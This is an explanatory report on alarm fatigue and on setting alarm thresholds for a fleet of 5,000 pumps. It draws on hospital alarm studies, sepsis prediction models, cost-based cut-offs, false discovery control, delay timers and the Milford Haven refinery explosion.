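A neonatal unit in the Netherlands is closer to a remote monitoring centre, because each baby has a private room and nurses often cannot see the baby when an alarm reaches their handheld device. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the doors of ten babies' rooms and recorded 5,451 critical alarms. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms that occurred when no nurse was in the room.

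Most of the alarms ended before anyone could have arrived. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, while nurses who came within the 90 seconds typically took 55 seconds. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for alarms about a ventilator problem.

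Nurses also responded to some babies more than others, and the number of alarms does not explain the difference well. Two babies set off far more alarms than the rest, 1,573 and 1,284. For alarms of the same type and length, nurses were much less likely than average to come for the first baby, who had chronic lung disease, and more likely than average to come for the second. They were most likely to come for a baby who developed a serious infection. Ten babies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits better with nurses using context than with nurses being worn down by the number of alarms.

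In a questionnaire, most of the unit's nurses called critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. They usually looked at the handheld device first and considered what they knew about the baby. More than half wanted the device to show the monitor's waveforms too. Joshi and colleagues did not independently judge which alarms needed a response, so their study can show that nurses respond selectively, but not whether they respond to the right alarms.

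*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports on nine nurses who explained their decisions aloud while observers followed them. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside a room, most often because they knew something reassuring, such as that a medical team was already with the child. They thought treatment was necessary in only 14 of 207 cases. But they commented on only about a third of the alarms the monitors logged. They may not have heard the others, or may have stopped noticing them, and an observer who records only spoken reasons cannot tell which.

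Some nurses adjust an alarm's limits and then note whether it keeps ringing. A nurse in Taiwan told Lu, Kuo and colleagues (*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, 2024) that if an alarm keeps ringing after such an adjustment, something may be wrong with the patient.

Experience can also make people complacent. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), a nurse manager in Beijing said that harm connected with alarms seemed rare, so she sometimes gave them less attention. The pump analysts are in a similar position, since most ignored alarms have no consequences and nobody is standing beside the machine to call for help.

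### What fatigue questionnaires measure

A company could try to measure alarm fatigue by surveying its analysts. Hospitals often do this with their staff, but *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. The survey scores also do not reliably rise and fall with workload.

Seok, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*, surveyed 90 intensive care nurses in Seoul. The nurses scored fairly high on both alarm fatigue and workload, but the correlation between the scores was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Nurses with more patients reported a higher workload but not more alarm fatigue. Those who already knew the term "alarm fatigue" reported more of it, which suggests that the score partly reflects how people have learned to describe their work. Answers to the fatigue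 questions were also only moderately consistent with one another, which alone would weaken any correlation with the fatigue score.

Time at work does not clearly predict the scores either. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital in early 2024, found no significant difference in scores between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

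A low fatigue score can be a bad sign, because it may mean that people don't rely on the alerts. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the hospital's record system had no effective alerts: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Analysts who no longer open the pump alarms might report little fatigue for the same reason.

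### The effect of repetition

Medical record software logs every alarm and how the clinician responded, so researchers can measure workload and repetition separately. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York over three and a half years. The software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

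More than a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder with each five-percentage-point rise in this share, and 30% less likely with each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients they saw in a year made no measurable difference. Overload therefore seems to depend more on how many reminders arrive at once than on how much other work a person has.

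Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, in which people respond less to the same alarm over time. They tracked responses to six new reminders after they were introduced and found no steady decline. But in an earlier study they cite, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The study does not prove that repetition lowers acceptance. A clinician may have rejected a reminder for a good reason, such as the patient refusing the vaccine, and will then reject it each time it returns. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of the reminders, which does not fit a simple overload explanation.

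For the pumps, repetition matters because a developing fault can set off an alarm every day. If analysts behaved like these clinicians, acceptance would fall by about 40% when repeats rose from a quarter of all alarms to half. The earlier calculation, in which a week of daily alarms had a 79% chance of at least one response, assumed that the seventh alarm is as likely to get a response as the first. After six dismissals, the seventh is probably less likely to get one, unless it shows something new, such as a rise in vibration since the day before.

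### Attempts to reduce hospital alarms

Hospitals can often eliminate a large share of their alarms with fairly simple changes. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, describe an earlier project in which staff replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every day. Alarms per bed fell by 47% in one unit and 44% in another, while the number of critical alarms did not change. They also cite evidence that waiting 15 seconds before sounding low-oxygen alarms halves their number. The delay works because many of these alarms are brief. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 94% of the unit's oxygen alarms were lower-priority, and that two thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them.

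It is less certain whether people then respond better to the remaining alarms. Yousefinya and colleagues tested a manual and workshops on alarm settings with 60 nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit. They observed the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, the predictive value rose from about 20% to 51%, and the share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%.

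That last figure overstates the improvement, because the nurses were partly taking over from assistants and other staff. The share of alarms that anyone answered rose from 57% to 66%. The study had no comparison unit. The number of true alarms also almost doubled, which better settings would not obviously cause, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period. The counts are not fully reliable either, since one breakdown has 33 breathing-rate alarms after the training and another has 69.

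*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) used a simulator, which allowed better control over conditions. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins while doing other tasks. Half of them faced 18 alarms, and the other half faced 11 because the researchers had removed seven that called for no action. The group with fewer alarms answered 87% of them, compared with 69% in the other group, and reported a somewhat lower workload. Across both groups, people who reported a higher workload answered a smaller share of alarms.

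This seems to support the explanation that nurses have too many alarms, but there is room for doubt. Both groups faced the same eight actionable alarms. Participants with 18 alarms answered about 12 on average, so they could have answered all eight actionable ones and skipped only alarms that needed no action. Shanmugham and colleagues do not report the two kinds separately. A company that cuts its pump alarms could likewise mistake a higher response rate for better fault detection, since the rate will rise even if analysts find no more faults than before.

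If nobody improves the alarm settings, staff may change them on their own. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that, while the system was being introduced, nurses who could not distinguish false alarms from real ones began to ignore the monitors. Observers also saw them move the thresholds to extreme values or switch the alarm off. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, 48 studies examined the alarms of wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones.

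### Sepsis models

A sepsis model resembles a fleet model more closely than a bedside monitor does, because it scores every patient in a hospital from their records, and few of those patients have sepsis at any one time. The most widely used sepsis model is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic released in 2018 and replaced with a second version in 2022.

The first version did badly in independent tests. Andrew Wong and colleagues published the best-known of these in 2021. It was an external validation, which tests a model on patients other than those used to build it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites their finding that, among admitted patients, the model flagged 33% of those with sepsis and 12% of its alarms were correct. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor.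 A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that depends on the order comes too late to help.

The second version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one scored 0.82 to 0.92. With thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered a related test or antibiotics, depending on the health system.

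These figures count each patient once, but staff may get several alarms for the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap, with six false alarms for each true one when counted by patient and 24 when predictions were assessed hour by hour. Likewise, a pump model with a predictive value of 15% per pump could be right much less often per alarm if healthy pumps set off alarms repeatedly.

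Many hospitals mute further alarms about a patient for some hours after the first. In the 2026 validation, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms but left the predictive value low. More seriously, it cut the AUROC in the hour-by-hour analysis from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alarm early, and muting then hides the alarms nearer the time when treatment would help. This does less harm if someone investigates the first alarm properly and keeps watching the patient. If they dismiss it, muting removes the alarms that would prompt a second look as the illness develops.

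Even the share of correct alarms depends on how researchers define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, 11.4% of alarms were correct under a definition common in research, and 6.8% under one that US hospitals use for quality reporting. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, an early step when sepsis is suspected, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so part of the model's apparent skill came from patients whom doctors were already investigating.

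The Epic model's early results contrast with those of another sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported lower mortality among patients with sepsis when a clinician promptly confirmed the TREWS alarm than when nobody did. Clinicians may well have acted on TREWS and ignored the Epic model partly because TREWS was more accurate. Wong and colleagues note that even the Epic model's second version generally scores below the published results for TREWS.

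But the two studies measured different things. The 2021 validation tested the Epic model's predictions and did not track how clinicians responded to each alarm, so it cannot show that they ignored correct ones. The TREWS study did track responses, but clinicians decided which alarms to confirm. They may have confirmed alarms faster when a patient had clear signs of infection or when the ward was quiet, and either could improve the patient's chances even without the model. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. A trial that randomly assigned which patients' alarms clinicians saw would give a much clearer answer.

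The 2026 studies do not settle the matter. Two of them hid the alarms from clinicians. Clinicians did see the alarms in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but that study was not designed to measure the effect on survival. It could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. Using repair orders to test a pump model has the same weakness, because an alarm can lead someone to order a repair that the pump did not need.

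## Setting alarm thresholds across a fleet

Repair orders can make a pump model look more accurate than it is, and so can a test set with too many faults. Published tests often contain a much larger share of faults than a working fleet, because researchers need enough faults to measure a model's accuracy. A company choosing a threshold has to correct published results for its own fleet's fault rate. It can then weigh wasted inspections against missed faults, and allow for the alarms its analysts will ignore.

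### Correcting test results for the base rate

Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a neural network on simulated NASA data to predict how many operating cycles a jet engine has left. A prediction of 30 cycles or fewer counted as an alarm. Of 100 test engines, 25 had 30 or fewer cycles left. The model correctly flagged 24 of them and falsely flagged 3 of the other 75. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate were both 4%, and 89% of its alarms were correct.

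In the pump fleet, where only 0.2% of machines have a fault, the same error rates would give a much lower predictive value:

(0.002 × 0.96) / (0.002 × 0.96 + 0.998 × 0.04) = 4.6%

The analysts would receive about 10 true alarms and 200 false ones a day.

This figure is rough. With three false alarms among 75 engines, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly lie between 1% and 11%, which would put the predictive value between 16% and 2%. The false-alarm rate might also be lower in a fleet of mostly young machines, because the model would flag an engine with more than 80 cycles left only if its prediction were at least 50 cycles too low, and its typical error for such engines was about 19 cycles. But the rate could be higher on real machines, where loose cables can cause false alarms that don't occur in simulated engines.

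Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to correct the probability a model gives for a single case. If b is the base rate in the training data and b′ the base rate in the fleet, the correction amounts to:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose a model trained on data with 25% faults gives a pump a 90% probability of a fault. The odds are 9 to 1, and the correction multiplies them by 0.006, so the probability in the fleet is only about 5%. A probability of 99% becomes 37%. The correction assumes that the fleet and the training data differ only in their base rates, so faulty pumps look the same in both, as do healthy pumps.

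### The cost rule

Meyer's rule for an operator deciding whether to respond to an alarm can also tell a company when to raise one. Let C be the cost of an inspection that finds nothing wrong. Let B be the net loss that the company avoids by acting on a true alarm, after paying for the inspection and the repair. For a pump with probability p of a fault, the alarm is worth raising when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

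Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it for that decision. If a wasted inspection costs 500 and a true alarm saves 20,000, one true alarm covers the cost of 40 wasted inspections, and the cut-off is a fault probability of 500 / 20,500, or 2.4%.

The rule also shows what an existing cut-off implies about costs. A cut-off of 50%, a common default in software, implies that a missed fault is no worse than a wasted inspection. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, studied alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. They assumed that missing an attack is 10 times as costly as investigating a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 9%. They compared this with acting only on scores of 70% or more, which would make sense only if a false alarm were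 more than twice as costly as a missed attack. The 70% cut-off led to many more missed attacks in their simulation, which involved no real analysts.

The 2.4% cut-off applies to each pump separately, and the alarms' average predictive value will be higher than that. Moving from the tight pump threshold to the loose one adds 2 true alarms and about 45 false ones. About 4% of the added alarms are true, which is above the cut-off, so the looser setting is worth it if operators answer every alarm.

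The costs are harder to get right than the formula. Elkan gives an example from a widely used German loan dataset, whose cost table charges a bank 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one. The two entries should be equal, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money whoever asked for it. The mistake comes from measuring some costs against what the bank has now and others against what it could have earned. A pump company would make a similar mistake if it counted the full cost of a breakdown as the saving from a correct alarm, without subtracting the cost of the repair.

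Another mistake is to count the same risk twice, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains for medicine. Suppose the model estimates the chance that a bearing is worn, and only half of worn bearings would fail before the next planned service. The company should then halve the saving, which raises the cut-off to 4.8%. But if the model estimates the chance of a breakdown, its probability already accounts for worn bearings that don't fail, so the company should not halve the saving.

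The saving also varies from pump to pump. If a spare takes over when a pump fails, acting on a true alarm might save only 1,000, and the cut-off would be 33%. If the failure would stop production and cost 200,000, the cut-off would be 0.25%. A single threshold for the whole fleet would send crews to pumps with spares too often and to pumps that can stop production too rarely.

The rule also needs real probabilities, but many models give only a score. Elkan notes that one common type of model gives probabilities that are too extreme but usually ranks cases in the right order. A company can correct this by checking how often past cases in each score range turned out to be faults. Because faults are so rare in the fleet, this may take months of records.

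### Allowing for how operators respond

If operators answer every alarm, the loose threshold finds 9 faults and wastes about 50 inspections, so it is worth 9 × 20,000 − 50 × 500, or 155,000 a day. The tight threshold finds 7 faults and wastes 5 inspections, which is worth 137,500.

Now suppose operators match probabilities, as most people in Bliss and colleagues' experiment did, so that the share of alarms they answer equals the share that are true. They answer 15% of alarms at the loose threshold, which is then worth about 24,000 a day, and 58% at the tight threshold, which is worth about 80,000. For the loose threshold to be worth as much as the tight one, operators would have to answer 80,000 / 155,000, or about 52%, of its alarms. If they answered every alarm at the tight threshold, that figure would rise to 89%.

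These figures are based on operators choosing at random which alarms to answer. If they can pick out the true ones, as the air traffic controllers apparently could, the loose threshold does much better. The figures are also based on ten new faulty pumps each day. Repeat alarms for the same fault would help the loose threshold most, because it starts with the lower response rate.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out the best threshold when false alarms make people less willing to respond. They estimate that answering the boy's cry costs the villagers $60 and that a wolf would eat sheep worth $600, so he should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. But the villagers will not put up with that many false alarms. In the simplest version of the model, every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, responding costs almost nothing, and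 a threshold of t leads people to answer a share t of warnings. The loss avoided is then proportional to

t × (1 − t²) / 2

This is largest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. If people answered every warning, the best threshold would be close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that the UK weather service used a 60% threshold for early warnings of severe weather, which is hard to justify by costs alone.

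Raising the threshold helps little when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith find that it cuts the expected cost by less than 5% in such cases. These people respond only to near-certain warnings, which a forecaster can seldom give. The pump company gains far more because its model still finds 7 faults out of 10 at the tight threshold. If a weaker model found only one fault at that threshold and raised one false alarm, and operators answered half of its alarms, the tight threshold would be worth about 10,000 a day, less than the loose threshold's 24,000.

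Trust also depends on what happened recently. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a town whose trust in warnings rises after a correct one and falls after a false alarm or a miss. In one run, a decade of false alarms left the town poorly prepared, so a flood 12 years later did more damage even though forecasters had warned of it. The best threshold was fairly high even when responding to a warning cost nothing. Trust mattered most where floods were rare, because forecasters had few chances to win it back. Only 0.2% of pumps have faults, so an analyst who handles a small part of the fleet may also go a long time between true alarms.

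Sawada and colleagues built the loss of trust into their model, so the simulation cannot show that it happens. The studies of real warnings they review disagree. In one, US areas with more false tornado alarms had more tornado deaths and injuries. In another, people who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to protect themselves. A company should therefore measure how its own analysts respond to false alarms before it raises a threshold to keep their trust.

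The company could also keep the loose threshold and require an inspection for every alarm. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates that when an aid is much better than a person at detecting something, a person who trusts it too little makes the combined result worse than the aid's alone. If the analysts cannot tell true alarms from false ones, inspecting every alarm would be worth 155,000 a day, against 24,000 if they match probabilities. Roulston and Smith prefer to give people the probability itself. If an analyst sees that one alarm has a 60% chance of being true and another has a 3% chance, they have a reason to answer the first.

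### Controlling errors across 5,000 pumps

A company that has seen too few faults to estimate their probability can still calculate a p-value, the probability that a healthy pump would have a score at least as extreme as the one observed. Flagging every pump with a p-value below 5% would produce about 250 false alarms a day. The problem also exists within a single machine. *Scalable Architecture for Anomaly Detection and Visualization in Power Generating Assets* (Jain, Tailor and colleagues, 2017) points out that ten independent sensors, each tested at 5%, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

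The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the fleet below 5% a day, the company flags only pumps with p-values up to 0.05 / 5,000, or 0.00001. This avoids nearly all false alarms but misses many faults.

A company can usually accept some false alarms as long as enough of the alarms are true. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen target. The company sorts the pumps' p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth smallest with k / 5,000 times the target. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below that threshold and flags the k pumps with the smallest p-values. The table shows a made-up day with a 20% target.

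| Rank (k) | p-value | Limit (k × 0.00004) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.000008 | 0.00008 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.00012 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00018 | 0.00016 | No |
| 5 | 0.00019 | 0.00020 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.00021 | 0.00024 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.00026 | 0.00028 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.00045 | 0.00032 | No |

If no later pump passes, the company flags the first seven, including the fourth, which failed its own comparison. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first two. The procedure works because about 1.3 healthy pumps (5,000 × 0.00026) should have p-values of 0.00026 or lower by chance, which is just under 20% of the seven flagged.

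*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) compares these methods in a simulation with 20 data streams, of which 5 had changed. Without correction, the test found nearly all the changes, but 26% of its alarms were false. Bonferroni cut the false share to 0.1% but found only 61% of the changes. Benjamini–Hochberg found 91%, and 4.8% of its alarms were false, against a target of 5%. Because a quarter of the streams had changed, the simulation is weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a fleet where one pump in 500 is faulty.

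For a rough calculation, suppose the scores of healthy and faulty pumps follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres 3.6 standard deviations apart. This reproduces both the loose and the tight threshold and gives approximate results for the other methods.

| Method | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Daily value if operators answer all | Daily value if they answer only the share that is true |
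|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 2.6 | 0.05 | 51,000 | 50,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 20% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 112,000 | 90,000 |
| Tight threshold | 7 | 5 | 137,500 | 80,000 |
| Cost rule, 2.4% | 8.7 | 31 | 158,000 | 35,000 |
| Loose threshold | 9 | 50 | 155,000 | 24,000 |

The cost rule works best when operators answer every alarm, and Benjamini–Hochberg works best when they match probabilities. But its 20% false discovery rate target happens to suit these costs and this model. Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't account for the cost of a missed fault, so a company that copied the 5% target common in research would miss more than half of its faults.

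The procedure also needs very fine p-values. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe how to get p-values from any model by comparing each new score with n scores from normal running:

p = (number of normal scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 / (n + 1). With 1,000 normal scores it is about 0.001, and Benjamini–Hochberg with a 20% target could flag pumps only if at least 25 of the 5,000 scored higher than everything in the normal data. To flag a single pump on its own, the company needs about 25,000 normal scores.

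Errors that many pumps share are a more serious problem. The basic guarantee in *On the Benjamini–Hochberg method* assumes that the healthy cases are independent of one another. In the earlier example, a sensor update pushed about 300 healthy pumps over the loose threshold, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.01. About 350 pumps would then have p-values below 0.01, and Benjamini–Hochberg would flag all of them. Of these alarms, 97% would be false, though the company had set a limit of 20%.

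A simpler method is to pass on a fixed number of alarms each day, such as those for the 12 pumps with the highest scores. The model then only has to rank the pumps correctly, and the analysts always know how much work to expect. On a normal day, the results would be similar to those from the tight threshold. But if a bad batch of seals damaged 100 pumps at once, most of them would have to wait, and after the sensor update the list might contain hardly any real faults.

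Some companies set a maximum false-alarm rate instead, which can produce far more alarms than the percentage suggests. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the example of a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that detector would produce about three false alarms a day, and a fleet of 5,000 would produce more than 14,000. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a system that listens for hidden road hazards produced 58 false alarms per hour of driving at a nominal rate of 1%, although the estimate comes from only about six minutes of hazard-free recording. A limit on alarms per analyst per day is easier to understand and less prone to error.

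None of these methods can compare pumps fairly if some always run hotter than others. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model of normal behaviour to each sensor on each machine. Sharma grouped the data into six flight conditions and compared each reading with others from the same condition, so a temperature that is normal at full thrust would still stand out at low thrust.

Separate baselines need a lot of history, though. A pump scored once a day has 365 scores after a year, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.003, far above the 0.00004 that a lone alarm would need. The company can get around this by measuring how far each pump is from its own normal level and pooling those differences across similar pumps. A separate baseline can also hide a fault that was present when the company collected the data, because the model learned it as normal.

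### Delay timers and deadbands

A noisy reading can cross a threshold many times in an hour and set off an alarm each time. Engineers call this chattering, and they usually control it with delay timers and deadbands.

An on-delay timer raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings have crossed the threshold, and an off-delay timer clears it only after several consecutive readings have returned to normal. A deadband sets different levels for starting and clearing an alarm. For example, *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a simulated chemical plant run by AI agents, uses alarms that start when a reading reaches a limit L and stop only when it falls below L − h. The deadband reduces repeated alarms but doesn't prevent the first one.

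The deadband should be wider than the noise but not so wide that the alarm stays on after the problem has gone. The ISA, an automation engineers' society, gives the example of a pressure gauge that runs from 0 to 100, with a normal reading of 50 and an alarm at 60. A deadband of 1% is smaller than the noise, so the alarm would chatter. With a deadband of 10%, the alarm would not clear until the pressure fell below its normal level. A setting of about 2% avoids both problems.

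Industry guides offer starting values for each type of sensor, but the values sometimes differ. For liquid levels, exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* gives 2%, and Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* gives 5%. Both give 5% for flow, 2% for pressure and 1% for temperature. A company should adjust these values to the noise in its own sensors.

Delay timers can remove many false alarms when the causes are brief. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a study of 6,701 trauma patients in which a two-second delay would have removed 25% of alarms and a five-second delay would have removed 49%.

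In theory the effect is much larger. Suppose each healthy pump has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold on any day, and the company waits for three crossings in a row. If the days are independent, the chance of a false alarm over any three days is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if a pump that crosses the threshold one day has a 50% chance of crossing it again the next, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. That is 2,500 times as high and would mean about 12 false alarms a day across the fleet. A sensor with a permanent error would cross the threshold every day, so waiting would only postpone its false alarm.

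Readings from real machines are often correlated in this way. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017) note in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes* that most design methods assume uncorrelated readings, although automatic controls create strong correlations even where there were none. For instance, a controller that corrects a temperature slowly can leave it slightly high for many readings in a row.

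Calculating scores from overlapping periods makes them more correlated, because one odd reading affects several scores. In simulations for *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026), a monitor of this kind checked 20 connections over 151 overlapping periods. It raised a false alarm in 90% of the runs in which nothing had changed, even though each test had only about a 1% chance of one. A higher threshold and a longer delay reduced this to 10%, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes, compared with none at the loosest setting.

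The threshold and the delay therefore have to be set together. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which deals with alarms about business processes, searches for the best combination of the two. A faulty pump with a 90% chance of crossing the loose threshold each day would have only a 73% chance of crossing it three days in a row if the days were independent. A lower threshold could recover some of the missed detections. The company also has to consider how fast a fault develops. A three-day delay hardly matters for a bearing that can run another six months, but it could be too long for a leaking seal.

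### How tuning goes wrong

Analysts complain about false alarms because they see them every day, but they don't see a missed fault until the pump breaks down. A company that raises the threshold after each complaint can easily go too far. If it moved from the tight threshold to one as strict as Bonferroni, the share of correct alarms would rise from 58% to 98%, and the analysts would probably be pleased. But the model would miss seven faults in ten instead of three, and its daily value would fall from 137,500 to 51,000 even if analysts answered every alarm.

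Developers can make the same choice before anyone complains. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes software that forecasts the reliability of AI agents eight hours ahead. About three quarters of its combined forecasts were too optimistic. Liu calls this intentional, because it avoids "undue operational anxiety", and says correcting it would put more red alerts on the dashboard. Liu added a second, almost unbiased forecasting method as a cross-check, but operators who see only the optimistic forecast would have no way of knowing that it was designed to give fewer warnings to avoid worrying them.

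The company's records can also be misleading, because it usually learns a pump's true condition only when someone inspects it. Suppose analysts answer 15% of the loose threshold's 59 daily alarms and the software records the rest as false. On average, it records only 1.4 of the 9 true alarms as true, so the predictive value appears to be 2.3% instead of 15%. Because 2.3% is just below the cost rule's cut-off of 2.4%, the company could conclude that the alarms are not worth answering. To avoid this error, it should record unanswered alarms as unknown.

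Inspecting some pumps that raised no alarm would show how many faults the model misses, but choosing them at random is slow because, at the loose threshold, only about one in 5,000 has a fault. Under the same bell curves as before, each of the 50 pumps just below the threshold would have about a 1 in 125 chance of a fault, so inspecting those would find faults about 40 times as often. The company would still need a few random inspections, because some faults may not affect the score.

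The effect of a fixed threshold can change as the scores drift. If the healthy pumps' scores rose by half a standard deviation, the loose threshold would produce about 170 false alarms a day instead of 50, and somebody would soon notice. If all the scores fell by the same amount, the analysts would see only about 12 false alarms a day, which would look like an improvement, but the model would miss two faults a day instead of one.

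Resetting the threshold from recent scores would restore the usual number of alarms, but it can hide wear, just as retraining on recent data can. It is safer to keep a fixed set of scores from pumps that inspectors have confirmed are healthy, and compare new scores with it after every software update, sensor change or change in how the pumps run. If the scores have shifted, an engineer should find out why before anyone adjusts the threshold.

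## Matching the number of alarms to the people on duty

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce more alarms than the people on duty can handle. Refineries and chemical plants have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and their industry bodies publish targets for the number of alarms per operator. The company with 5,000 pumps can't simply copy those targets, because its analysts may need much longer for each alarm than a control room operator does. But it can likewise compare the time its alarms take to handle with the time its analysts have.

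### The explosion at Milford Haven

On Sunday 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes what followed in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Staff shut down most of the affected units but tried to keep the catalytic cracker running. A valve there had closed, but the control system showed it as open, so pumps kept filling a vessel that couldn't drain. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, where a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began.

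During those five hours, the staff faced what HSE calls a "barrage of alarms". According to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, which works out to one every 2.4 seconds. They also had no screen that gave an overview of the process. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, since HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed and the attempt to keep the unit running.

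Other plants have had similar rates. Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. In Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, the consultant David Strobhar describes a refinery operator who switches on an automatic control program and receives 230 alarms in five minutes. Half an hour later, the rate peaks at 340 in five minutes. The refinery avoids a major accident but destroys the catalyst in another unit.

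### Targets for alarm load

EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published the first widely used targets in 1999. ISA published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted a version of it as IEC 62682 in 2014. The current editions are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), often called EEMUA 191; ISA-18.2 (2016), which ISA has begun to revise; and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

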